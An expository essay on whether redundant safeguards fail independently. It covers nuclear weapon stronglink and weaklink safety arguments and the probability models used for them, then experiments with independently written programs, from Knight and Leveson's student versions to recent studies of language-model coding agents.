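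### Three hard cases

If a designer installs two copies of the same mechanism with different patterns, they pass Brewer's check on the signals, since changing one pattern would require changes to only one link. But the patterns protect only against false signals. A shock that breaks a part in one copy will probably break the same part in the other. Suppose each copy fails mechanically in one accident in 1,000, and a tenth of those failures come from a weakness that defeats both copies at once. Both would then fail in about one accident in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Mounting the copies at different angles, which Brewer includes in his list, would help against a blow from one direction but not against heat.

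The stronglinks in the first-generation pair had different mechanisms but relied on the same weaklink, which is a milder problem. This does direct harm only in a fire in which the weaklink, a capacitor, melts too late. Both stronglinks then lose their backup, whereas a second weaklink of a different kind would give the warhead another chance to become inoperable.

A shared weaklink is also harder to place. Plummer and Greenwood say a weaklink should ideally sit beside its stronglink, so that both get equally hot. One capacitor can sit beside both stronglinks only if they are close together, and then the same local damage can reach both. The detonator stronglink avoids this problem because its weaklink is the pellet inside it.

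In the last case, one team designs two quite different mechanisms but makes both from the same metal. Both links therefore soften at the same temperature, and if the team has overestimated the metal's strength, the error affects both. Requiring a second metal, a form of what software engineers call forced diversity, addresses the shared melting point but not any mistaken beliefs the team has about accidents. A second team might share those beliefs. For instance, two teams of early weapon designers would probably both have trusted a short circuit to ground to make the weapon a dud.

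Brewer therefore calls for different design teams and for independent reviewers who search for dependencies between the two designs. Plummer and Greenwood describe a similar arrangement for US weapons. A safety group with its own funding and management reports where a design departs from the safety principles, but does not judge whether the departure is acceptable. Such a group can find a shared metal in a parts list, but a shared assumption is harder to find because the reviewers may hold it too.

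## The argument that two stronglinks fail independently

Engineers cannot show by testing that two stronglinks fail together less than once in a million accidents, so they have to argue for it. Most of the argument is in Brewer's 2009 slides, including the rule he quotes from D'Antonio, and the ENDS principle of inoperability supplies the rest. Its premises are:

- In every credible accident, each safety subsystem fails with a probability of at most one in 1,000.
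- The failure of one subsystem does not start a chain of events that makes the other fail.
- No single event damages or bypasses both subsystems.
- Each weaklink fails before its stronglink does.

If these premises are all true, the probabilities multiply, and both subsystems fail in at most one accident in a million. The argument needs the premise about weaklinks because no stronglink's failure probability stays at or below one in 1,000 in a long fire. The word "event" has to cover things that happened before the accident, such as a bad batch of metal or a mistaken calculation, because these can also make both links fail.

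Brewer calls multiplying the failure probabilities of separate subsystems "mathematically expedient" and warns that it "requires great confidence in the degree of independence achieved". The evidence is much better for some of the independence argument's premises than for others.

### One in a thousand in every credible accident

Engineers defend the figure of one in 1,000 mainly with physics. A metal melts at the same temperature even in a fire nobody foresaw. Brewer's 2014 slides rank inherent safety as the best option, and the old removable capsules are a good example of it. Passive safety, such as a capacitor that melts without anything having to switch it off, is good if the physics is solid for the relevant accidents. Active safety, where a device has to act, is acceptable on the same condition. Plummer and Greenwood write that stronglinks have always been mechanical because mechanical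 devices are predictable.

According to Weaver, the laboratories simulate the mechanical, thermal and electrical behavior of components, subsystems and whole weapons. They use physical tests to calibrate the simulations and to learn about accidents too complicated to simulate accurately. This work continues long after production ends, to account for aging and any findings from stockpile inspections.

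One objection is that somebody has to decide which accidents are credible. Brewer's 2009 slides define abnormal environments as all possible environments other than normal ones, but add that the emphasis is usually on credible ones. Weaver warns that a future accident may be one that engineers had judged infeasible. The ENDS reply is that a passive feature protects against accidents nobody has listed. This is convincing for heat, because any fire that gets hot enough will melt the capacitor, but less convincing for mechanical damage, where the result can depend on the direction and order of the blows.

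The evidence for the two links also overlaps. If engineers use one fire model for both, and the model understates how hot a fire gets, both failure estimates of one in 1,000 are too low. Using different mechanisms in the two links does not prevent this error, because the mistake is in the analysis.

### Chains of events

The argument requires slightly less than independence. The risk that both links fail is at most one in a million if A fails in at most one in 1,000 accidents and B fails in at most one in 1,000 of the accidents in which A has failed. D'Antonio's requirement that each subsystem work even if the others have failed is a version of this condition without the numbers.

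Engineers can test part of the independence argument directly by disabling one link and then exposing the other to heat, shock or stray voltage. This shows whether losing the first link causes the second to fail. Because the engineers disabled the first link gently, the test does not show how the second behaves in accidents that would break the first. To learn that, they would have to test the second link under conditions severe enough to break the first.

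The layout of the weapon makes this more important. Weaver describes the sets of stronglinks, weaklinks and barriers as nested, with the outer set protecting the inner one. When the outer set fails, the inner one may be exposed to heat or current that it has not experienced before, so its figure of one in 1,000 has to be correct without that protection.

Weaver's warning that independence gets harder to achieve with complexity applies especially to paired stronglinks. The W76-1's electrical stronglink has 250 parts, and two devices of that size have 62,500 pairs of parts with one part from each device. Distance and barriers rule out an interaction for nearly all of these pairs, but engineers have to justify ruling them out. Independence is easier to argue for devices with fewer parts, which is one reason for Donnell's rule that a weapon should have as few safety-critical features as possible.

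### Events that defeat both links

Brewer's 2014 slides sort the ways energy could cause a detonation into three groups. In a front-door scenario, the weapon's own firing equipment, or another compatible internal source, operates the detonation system. In a side-door scenario, energy from some other source operates that system. In a back-door scenario, something sets off the high explosive directly.

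The case for multiplying the failure probabilities of two stronglinks is clearest for the front door, where the energy has to pass both. Energy that reaches the detonators by another route bypasses both links, so the barrier has to keep it out. For the back door, protection comes from the design of the nuclear explosive. Weaver notes that Walske also required every weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the high explosive goes off from a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation is below one in a million.

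Engineers have already found one gap in this premise. Independence between the links inside the firing set did not protect the exposed cables, so Lawrence Livermore developed the detonator stronglink.

Limited space leaves other gaps, because designers cannot always give the two links different energy couplings and weaklinks, as Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge.

The premise also has to hold in almost every accident. Suppose that one accident in 100,000 includes an event that defeats both links, and that the links fail independently in all the others. The total risk is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or eleven times the limit. Making each link ten times more reliable would only reduce it to about 10⁻⁵. Exceptions to the premise therefore have to be rarer than one accident in a million. Engineers who split the requirement between two links have to justify another one-in-a-million claim, and they can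 do so only by reasoning about the design.

### Checking a claim of independence

Brewer's 2014 slides give a procedure for this reasoning. Engineers write down specific propositions about the two subsystems and support each one with theory, analysis and experiments. They state some of these positively, as in Brewer's example that the features isolating energy in subsystem 1 are independent of those in subsystem 2 when the weapon is exposed to high voltage. Because a proposition like this specifies the features and the type of accident, a critic can look for a counterexample.

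The negative version is a fill-in-the-blank statement that accidentally generating one thing "does not provide information aiding in" removing the isolation that another provides, because of three listed attributes. For two stronglinks, an engineer might write that accidentally generating the intent pattern gives no information that helps open the trajectory link, because the patterns differ, the signals come from different sources, and the links receive them at different times. Engineers also list the attributes under the headings of function, time and physical separation.

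The negative version is more demanding because completing the sentence takes three reasons, whereas a person asked whether two links are independent can simply agree. A blank left empty shows where the argument is weak. The negative version also matches Brewer's definition of independence as an absence of information.

He also asks whether, in the finished design, changing the electrical energy or information that enables the links would require modifying one or both safety features to keep the weapon predictably safe. If both would need modifying, they may not be independent. For a mechanical stimulus, he asks which features would need modifying at all. Engineers ask the same question about the unique signal to find stored copies of it.

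Brewer says that engineers can adapt the question to any change in the key elements of a weapon's safety design. Applied to the designs already described, it gives the following results:

| What changes | What engineers would have to modify | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The intent pattern | The intent link only | No shared signal |
| The material of a capacitor that serves as weaklink for both links | The backup for both links | Dependence in a fire |
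| The highest temperature engineers expect before the weaklink fails | Possibly both links | Dependence on one estimate |

The last row shows a limit of the method. Both links have to survive the same accidents, so a change in what engineers believe about accidents will usually affect both. Brewer acknowledges a similar problem when he writes that the ideal basis for independence is hard to achieve in a system built for specific goals. The check is good at finding shared signals and shared parts, but it doesn't estimate how strong a dependence is, even though a correlation of only 0.001 would double the risk.

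Engineers outside the design team look for departures from the same principles. Plummer and Greenwood describe a separately funded and managed safety group that starts its evaluation when the designers issue component requirements, while changes are still cheap. The group gives the military and the Department of Energy a final evaluation when the weapon is ready to enter the stockpile. Congress also authorizes outside reviews, such as the panel that Sidney Drell chaired in 1990. The reviewers are not responsible for the weapon's wartime performance, so they have less reason to overlook a safety problem. Their reviews can identify departures from the principles, but a list of departures does not give a probability of failure.

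### When fire weakens both links

The premise that each subsystem's failure probability stays within one in 1,000 is most doubtful in a fire. Weaver writes that fires from jet fuel or rocket propellant are among the most common accidents, and that even the most exotic alloys may weaken or melt in them. As in Wolfgang's fuel fire, engineers then rely on the claim that the weaklinks will have failed first.

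This claim is about the order of failures, so it has its own mathematics, which analysts working for Sandia have developed in a series of reports on the "probability of loss of assured safety", the probability that the stronglinks fail before the weaklinks have disabled the weapon. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry explain the name in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*. Once a weaklink has failed, safety is assured. If the stronglinks fail first, that assurance is lost, but the weapon will not necessarily operate. A detonation also requires energy of the right kind to arrive while the weapon is in that state, so the figure is not the probability of a detonation.

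Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, start with one weaklink and one stronglink. They need a curve for the temperature of each link during the fire, and a distribution of the temperatures at which each link fails, since manufactured parts vary. Each link fails at the moment it reaches its failure temperature. Together the curves and distributions give the probability that each link has failed by time t, and then

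P(loss of assured safety) = ∫ s(t) × [1 − W(t)] dt,

where s(t) is the probability density of the stronglink's failure time and W(t) is the probability that the weaklink has failed by time t. The integral adds up, over every moment of the fire, the chance that the stronglink fails just then while the weaklink is still intact.

Their simplest example can be worked by hand. The weaklink heats from 100°C at 2°C a minute and the stronglink at 2.1°C a minute. The weaklink is equally likely to fail at any temperature between 200°C and 600°C, and the stronglink at any temperature between 500°C and 1,000°C. By the time the stronglink reaches 625°C, the weaklink has reached 600°C and must have failed. So the stronglink can fail first only if it fails between 500°C and 625°C, a one-in-four chance. Over that range, the chance that the weaklink is still intact falls from about 30% to zero, averaging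 about 15%. Multiplying that average by the one-in-four chance gives a probability of loss of assured safety of 0.037.

A second example uses curves that Helton and colleagues chose to resemble the results of real analyses. The weaklink fails at about 310°C and the stronglink at about 560°C, with standard deviations of 8°C and 18°C. The probability comes out at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. It is this high, even though the failure temperatures are 250°C apart, because the stronglink heats faster than the weaklink. When the weaklink reaches 310°C, after about 12 minutes, the stronglink is already at about 476°C, which leaves a margin of about 84°C. Such temperature differences are why Plummer and Greenwood want each weaklink beside its stronglink.

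### Several links and one race

With two stronglinks and two weaklinks, analysts have to decide what counts as losing the race. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, give four definitions and a formula for each. To check their software, they also work out the answer when all the links have identical properties:

| Assured safety is lost if | Probability with two identical links of each type |
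|---|---|
| Both stronglinks fail before the first weaklink | 1/6 |
| Either stronglink fails before the first weaklink | 1/2 |
| Both stronglinks fail before the last weaklink | 1/2 |
| Either stronglink fails before the last weaklink | 5/6 |

These values come from counting the orders in which four identical links can fail. Two stronglinks and two weaklinks can be arranged in six equally likely orders, and only one puts both stronglinks first. The top row applies to a warhead in which the energy must pass both stronglinks and the loss of either weaklink disables the warhead. If the warhead stopped working only after both weaklinks had failed, the third row would apply, and the risk in this example would be three times as high.

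The hand-worked example can be extended to show what a second stronglink adds. Suppose that every stronglink heats and varies like the original stronglink, and every weaklink like the original weaklink. Using the definition in the top row gives:

| Links | Probability of loss of assured safety |
|---|---|
| One stronglink, one weaklink | 0.037 |
| Two stronglinks with identical failure temperatures, one weaklink | 0.037 |
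| Two stronglinks with independent failure temperatures, one weaklink | 0.0062 |
| Two stronglinks and two weaklinks, all independent | 0.0009 |

Multiplying 0.037 by itself gives 0.0014, but two independent stronglinks that share one weaklink have a failure probability more than four times as high. Nothing connects the stronglinks themselves, but in fires where the weaklink happens to survive unusually long, both have more time to fail before it does, so their failures are dependent. With a second weaklink, the failure probability is lower than the product, because either weaklink can stop both stronglinks. In this example at least, the designers who could not find room for a second weaklink gave up a significant safety benefit.

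### Where the models assume independence

The formulas for several links all assume that the links' failure times are independent, as the reports state. This assumption enters in three ways.

Helton and colleagues give the probability that all the stronglinks have failed by time t as the product of their separate probabilities, provided that the individual failures are independent. The calculation is therefore not evidence for independence, because the product would be the same if the links were dependent.

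Each link also gets its own failure temperature. In a 2004 example with two links of each type, Helton and colleagues give the two stronglinks the same distribution of failure temperatures but assume that the two failure temperatures are independent. A bad batch of metal that weakened both stronglinks would violate that assumption. The second row of the last table shows the extreme case, in which the second stronglink adds nothing.

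Helton and colleagues also treat the variation in the heat or pressure that each link experiences as independent. The 2013 report has an invented system in which three stronglinks fail when the pressure in one compartment gets too high, but they draw the deviation from the expected pressure separately for each link. They warn that these values "cannot be correlated" in their formulas. In a real compartment, a higher pressure than expected would affect all three links.

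It is not clear which way this biases the result. If a fire is hotter than expected everywhere, the weaklinks also fail sooner, and the order of failures may hardly change. Shared variation is dangerous when it affects the stronglinks but not the weaklinks, as a local hot spot or a weak alloy would.

For the same invented system, Helton and colleagues calculate the chance that any of the three stronglinks fails before a certain weaklink within 200 minutes. Numerical integration gives 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, and two kinds of random sampling give 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. The agreement is good evidence that they did the mathematics correctly, but not that the links fail independently, because all three methods assume independence.

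The models do allow for some shared uncertainty. Helton and colleagues distinguish random variation between parts from ignorance about fixed quantities, such as how fast heat flows between compartments. They represent the ignorance by drawing 100 combinations of values for the uncertain quantities and repeating the calculation for each. All the links in one calculation share the same combination, so they are independent only given that combination, and averaging the 100 results accounts for the dependence. This method captures only the dependence that comes from quantities analysts have thought to include.

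Helton and colleagues have since extended the models to links that fail some time after reaching a condition that leads to failure. This makes the race more realistic, since a part may not fail the instant it reaches a given temperature, but it does not address dependence between links.

Within these limits, the models are useful for showing how much of the margin between two melting points remains when the links heat at different rates, and which links matter most. They give much weaker support for a figure of one in a million, because that figure depends on the far tails of the distributions, where there are few or no test results. Helton and colleagues report seeing serious errors in important analyses that used normal distributions without cutting off their physically impossible tails.

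### Dependence through people

People design, build, inspect and maintain both stronglinks, and their tendency to overestimate how independent redundant arrangements are affects all this work. Brewer's 2009 slides also list an opposite bias, overestimating the chance that several things will all happen. An engineer who learns to multiply probabilities corrects the second bias but becomes more exposed to the first.

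Brewer describes three ways people make redundant safeguards dependent. The simplest is a shared mistake, such as a faulty test procedure or poor training in finding defects. If the inspectors at the Kansas City Plant, which builds both of the W76-1's stronglinks, had all learned the wrong way to look for a hairline crack, they could pass cracked parts in both devices, no matter how different the mechanisms were.

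Brewer also describes social shirking, in which people become less careful because they assume that others will catch what they miss. His example is a cursory inspection by someone who trusts a colleague's work. The problem applies to the several levels of safety review as well as to factory inspectors. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of three reviewers, working alone, would miss a certain flaw one time in ten. If they were independent, all three would miss it one time in 1,000. If the second and third relax after reading a favorable report and miss the flaw half the time, all three miss it one time in 40. Starting a review from the previous reviewer's conclusions makes this kind of dependence more likely.

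The third is overcompensation, where an added safeguard encourages people to take more risks. Brewer mentions reckless driving in safer cars, and childproof medicine bottles that led to more poisonings. Walske's limit does not account for this effect, because it applies per accident. If a military service trusted its two stronglinks enough to fly twice as many armed missions, and crashes doubled as a result, each warhead would still meet the one-in-a-million limit, but the yearly risk of a nuclear explosion would double.

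There is historical evidence of overconfidence, though not of overcompensation in this exact form. Weaver writes that before ENDS, people argued that existing practice was working, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, and that military statements after accidents called an accidental nuclear explosion "essentially impossible". ENDS has since made people more confident, with better reason. At a workshop in 2012, participants were mostly unconcerned about the safety of existing warheads, and one said it "is not something I lose sleep over." Weaver broadly agrees that the stockpile is safe, but points out that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe.

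He also describes a slower way for people to weaken the argument. US laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s and did not start work on the W76-1 until the mid-2000s. Much experience was lost, and the new engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices. Independence is especially easy to lose this way because inspecting either link alone may not reveal why the two differ. An engineer who changed the metal in one link to match the other, perhaps to simplify production, could make the links less independent even though each still worked and passed all its own tests.

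## Experiments with independently written programs

Software engineers can run two programs on a million inputs and count how often both fail, so they have been able to measure the dependence between failures. Weapon engineers can only argue about this kind of dependence, because nobody can put two stronglinks through a million crashes.

Most of the measurements concern *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. N teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on every input, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

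Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (January 1986) describes proposals to save money by testing two versions of a program against each other, because working out the right answers separately is expensive. Someone had suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Some working systems already used two versions. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and on Swedish railways around Gothenburg a disagreement turned the signals red. Like two stronglinks in series, these pairs are dangerous only if both members fail on the same occasion.

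### Two identical units on Ariane 501

Running the same program on two computers protects against a broken chip but not against a design fault, because both copies make the same mistake when given the same input. This happened on June 4, 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, the rocket lost all guidance and attitude information because both its inertial reference systems failed at the same time. The inquiry blamed specification and design errors in their software.

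According to a later BTW Media account, the software included a function inherited from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. The function tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, but the value was too large. Each unit then shut itself down, as specified for such an error. The two identical units failed about one data cycle apart.

The correlation between the units was 1 for this fault, so the second unit gave no protection against it. A separately written program might have handled the number correctly. But BTW Media reports that the specification for the units omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory data, and a second team would have worked from the same specification, including the instruction to shut down.

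### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students in senior and graduate computer science classes wrote nine programs at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, all in Pascal and from the same specification. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. The researchers answered questions by email, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone.

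The program was part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. It read up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results, using rules that varied with the input, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which was the launch decision. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of the 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier experiment.

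The students received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The researchers generated a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of operation if such events came every ten minutes.

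Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. On average, a version failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

### How often the versions failed together

Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
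|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent versions would also fail together occasionally, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often to expect it. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all the versions, of the chance that it alone fails. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), whereas 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

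The table can also be used to calculate how much a second version improves reliability. Two versions picked at random both fail on an average of about 13 inputs in a million. A system that fails only when both do is therefore about 54 times as reliable as a single version, compared with about 1,900 times if the versions failed independently. If one version has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 2%. This beta factor of 0.02 is enough to remove most of the benefit predicted by multiplying the failure probabilities. A majority vote among three versions fails on about 37 inputs in a million, a 19-fold improvement over a single version, compared with about 640-fold under independence.

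Some pairs differed greatly from the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. As a pair they were no better than version 8 alone, although the students who wrote them were on opposite sides of the country and had never worked together.

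### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which occurred in two or more versions. Faults in only one version were often ordinary slips, such as using the wrong variable to look up a number in a list. Shared faults tended to be misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the program had to use. Several others used the angle at one of three points to decide whether the points lie on a straight line. They remembered that the points are in line if the angle is zero, but forgot that they are also in line if it is 180 degrees.

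Versions that shared a fault did not always fail together. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. The forgotten 180 degrees caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Versions with different faults could also fail on the same input. The researchers later wrote that many of the faults behind coincident failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

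They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, an idea other researchers had already modeled mathematically. Another possibility was that debugging and testing catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the shared ones. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) includes an example that supports this. In a German experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, the specification was the source of only 12 of the 104 faults, but of 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

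### The critics and the reply

Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that a more rigorous process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper on the experiment.

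Avizienis described the work as a casual programming process with classroom programmers. The reply points out that the critics' own experiments also used students, and that being paid or working in the summer should not change which mistakes students make. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a Virginia student with none made faults that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs. The 27 programs also failed less often than the critics' own, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, although the reply concedes that Kelly may have chosen especially difficult inputs.

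Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. The researchers agreed that their procedure would not be good enough for such software, but said that the students had already tested their programs and that the acceptance test only checked that each one was fit for the experiment. They had deliberately kept it short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. They also cited a later experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

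The critics also thought that a six-page specification and a program of a few hundred lines left little room for diversity. Their own flight-control experiment at UCLA had a 64-page specification and programs of over 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both were small by industrial standards, and that the longer specification reduced diversity because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. This is a strong answer because teams that follow the same diagram step by step make fewer decisions of their own.

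The reply says that the two experiments had the same rules on communication between programmers, and that some of Knight and Leveson's students were 3,000 miles apart.

Joseph made a better point about the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the majority make the same error, whereas the experiment counted any input on which a majority failed as a system failure. The reply was that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on the application, since giving no answer is safe for a railway signal that can turn red but not for an aircraft that needs continuous control. The choice of definition made no difference in this experiment, because repeating the vote separately on each of the 241 results gave the same numbers.

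Finally, the critics said that the UCLA experiment contradicted the result, since the 82 faults its six teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted faults instead of coincident failures and had never tested independence.

The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't show that the process makes no difference. Bishop also notes, as the critics had not, that the logic of the launch interceptor task can hide some errors and make others appear together, so the task may be close to a worst case for coincident failures.

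### Later experiments with human programmers

NASA led a larger experiment, which David Eckhardt and colleagues published in 1991. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program that detects faulty sensors in an aircraft's or spacecraft's guidance unit and computes the craft's acceleration from the good ones. Knight and Leveson's reply reports that the versions did not fail independently over 921,000 inputs, and that the average failure rate was 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for a majority of three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop reports that an unbiased estimate showed only a fourfold improvement. The two figures cannot both describe the same average, but both are below the improvement of at least 50-fold that independence would have given.

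The spread also matters more here than the average, because an engineer who builds a system gets one particular triple. Between 60% and 80% of the triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode. But a tenth of them reduced the failure rate by 20% or less, and the engineer would not know in advance which kind they had.

A flight-control experiment with the company Rockwell gave some support to the critics' belief in a better process. Lyu used extensive acceptance tests and strict rules for communicating with the teams. After the first acceptance test, the average triple was about 13 times as reliable as one version, or 58 times if the voter could also correct a version's errors. After the second, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so every triple masked all the failures. But the individual versions had also become much better, so a buyer could have had most of that benefit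 by paying for one.

Les Hatton's *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) considers whether to write several versions of a program or one good one. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), Hatton concluded that several versions can be a worthwhile investment even if they are not independent. The launch interceptor figures make this plausible. Three versions cost about three times as much to write as one and gave a 19-fold improvement, so a developer who spent the same money on a single version would have to cut its failure rate 19-fold to match them. The costs are much harder to compare when the versions need separate maintenance for decades.

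Programming contests provide far more versions than any university class. In 2008, Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla published a study of tens of thousands of programs submitted to a contest website. They measured how much more reliable a pair of programs is than a single program, counting the pair as failing only when both programs fail. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues repeated the analysis on old submissions for three of the problems. The problem with the most submissions was a simple calculation about number sequences, for which they kept 15,295 programs by different authors and tested them on 5,000 inputs. They then discarded the worst programs step by step to see how the results changed as quality improved.

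When the remaining programs failed on an average of one input in 10,000, a random pair was 168 times as reliable as a single program. If failures had been independent, it would have been 10,000 times as reliable. When the programs failed on an average of one input in 10 million, a pair was about 1,900 times as reliable, compared with 10 million times under independence. The benefit of pairing therefore grew as the programs became more reliable, but it fell further short of what independence would predict.

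Even the figure of 1,900 does not show that the programs failed differently. Suppose that one program in 1,900 is faulty, and that all the faulty programs fail on the same single test. A random pair would then be 1,900 times as reliable as a single program, only because few pairs contain two faulty programs. The average failure rate would also be about one in 10 million, as in the data. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can inflate the results in this range.

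Programs in different languages usually made better pairs, especially if the languages were dissimilar. Pairing C with C++ helped little, while pairing C++ with Java or Pascal brought failures closer to independence. This agrees with the earlier contest studies, though the improvement varied from problem to problem.

### The launch interceptor again, with coding agents

Language models have removed much of the work of writing several versions. Ron and colleagues gave the original launch interceptor specification to coding agents, which are language models that can run and correct their own code. They used 23 models, in five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex, and had each model write one program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

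These programs failed less often on average than the students' programs. They averaged 387 failures each, and 27 never failed. But their failures were not independent, since two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Almost all of this came from one pattern. The number of pairs with identical failures and the distribution of failure counts imply that 16 of the 48 versions failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Eight were in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To find whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many agents calculated the circle through all three. But if the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also contains the points, so the programs sometimes wrongly concluded that they did not fit.

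Using different agent systems helped only a little. Among pairs in which both versions sometimes failed, the failures were identical in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system and in 87 of 158 pairs from different ones. No admitted Codex program failed, but this is stronger evidence that Codex was good at the task than that its failures are independent of those of other agents.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for a few versions, which compared a different angle from the one the reference program used. The specification allows both readings, and with limited precision they can give different answers. The cosine fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment also involved comparing angles, which is a reason to doubt their opinion that ambiguity played no part in the shared faults. But the circle mistake is hard to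 blame on the specification's wording.

The effect on a vote among three versions can be compared across the experiments:

| Experiment | Improvement from a majority of three | Improvement if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 19-fold | about 640-fold |
| NASA, four universities | 4-fold or 30-fold | at least 50-fold |
| Ron and colleagues, coding agents | 3-fold | about 1,250-fold |

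The agents' programs gained least from voting. In the students' experiment, Bishop counted at most 4 of the 27 versions with a similar fault, but a third of the agents' versions, 16 in all, failed on the same 419 inputs. About a quarter of all possible triples contain at least two of those versions, so the majority is wrong on all of those inputs. Voting still helped, because 68% of the triples never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions, and it masked one very bad version that failed 10,469 times. But this experiment used one specification and one program per combination, and another run could give a different group of matching failures.

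### Whether different models and prompts help

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a larger set of 224 contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, given a plain prompt, a prompt to reason step by step, or a prompt to find an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. About 66% of the pairs they compared failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, about 72% did.

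They counted a program, or a group that votes, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Single programs were reliable 88% of the time on average and groups of five 91%. They also calculated how much of the improvement expected from independence the vote actually achieved:

| How the group of five varied | Share of the expected improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 |
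| Same language | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.42 |
| Different prompting strategies | 0.44 |

Changing the model therefore made the most difference and changing the prompt almost none. Failures stayed nearly as similar even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution, an apparent form of forced diversity. Some pairs of models did much better than average, and groups of five from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the expected improvement. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The best pair reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, so a developer with one very good model could lose reliability by letting weaker ones vote.

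The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying mistake. For example, 34 programs for a grid problem showed 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from looking only at totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Only coincident failures matter to a vote on these tests, but programs with the same mistake might well fail together on other inputs. The study left out the largest frontier models. It also excluded problems that most programs had solved, so the failure rates are not typical of easier work.

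Almeida and colleagues are more optimistic about diversity, partly because they could pair language models with people. They had 14 models write programs for their three contest problems and compared them with the old human submissions, which date from before language models were in wide use. The following figures show how many times more reliable a pair was than one program:

| Problem and average failure rate | Two people | Two models' programs | One of each | Independence |
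|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factorial divisibility, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

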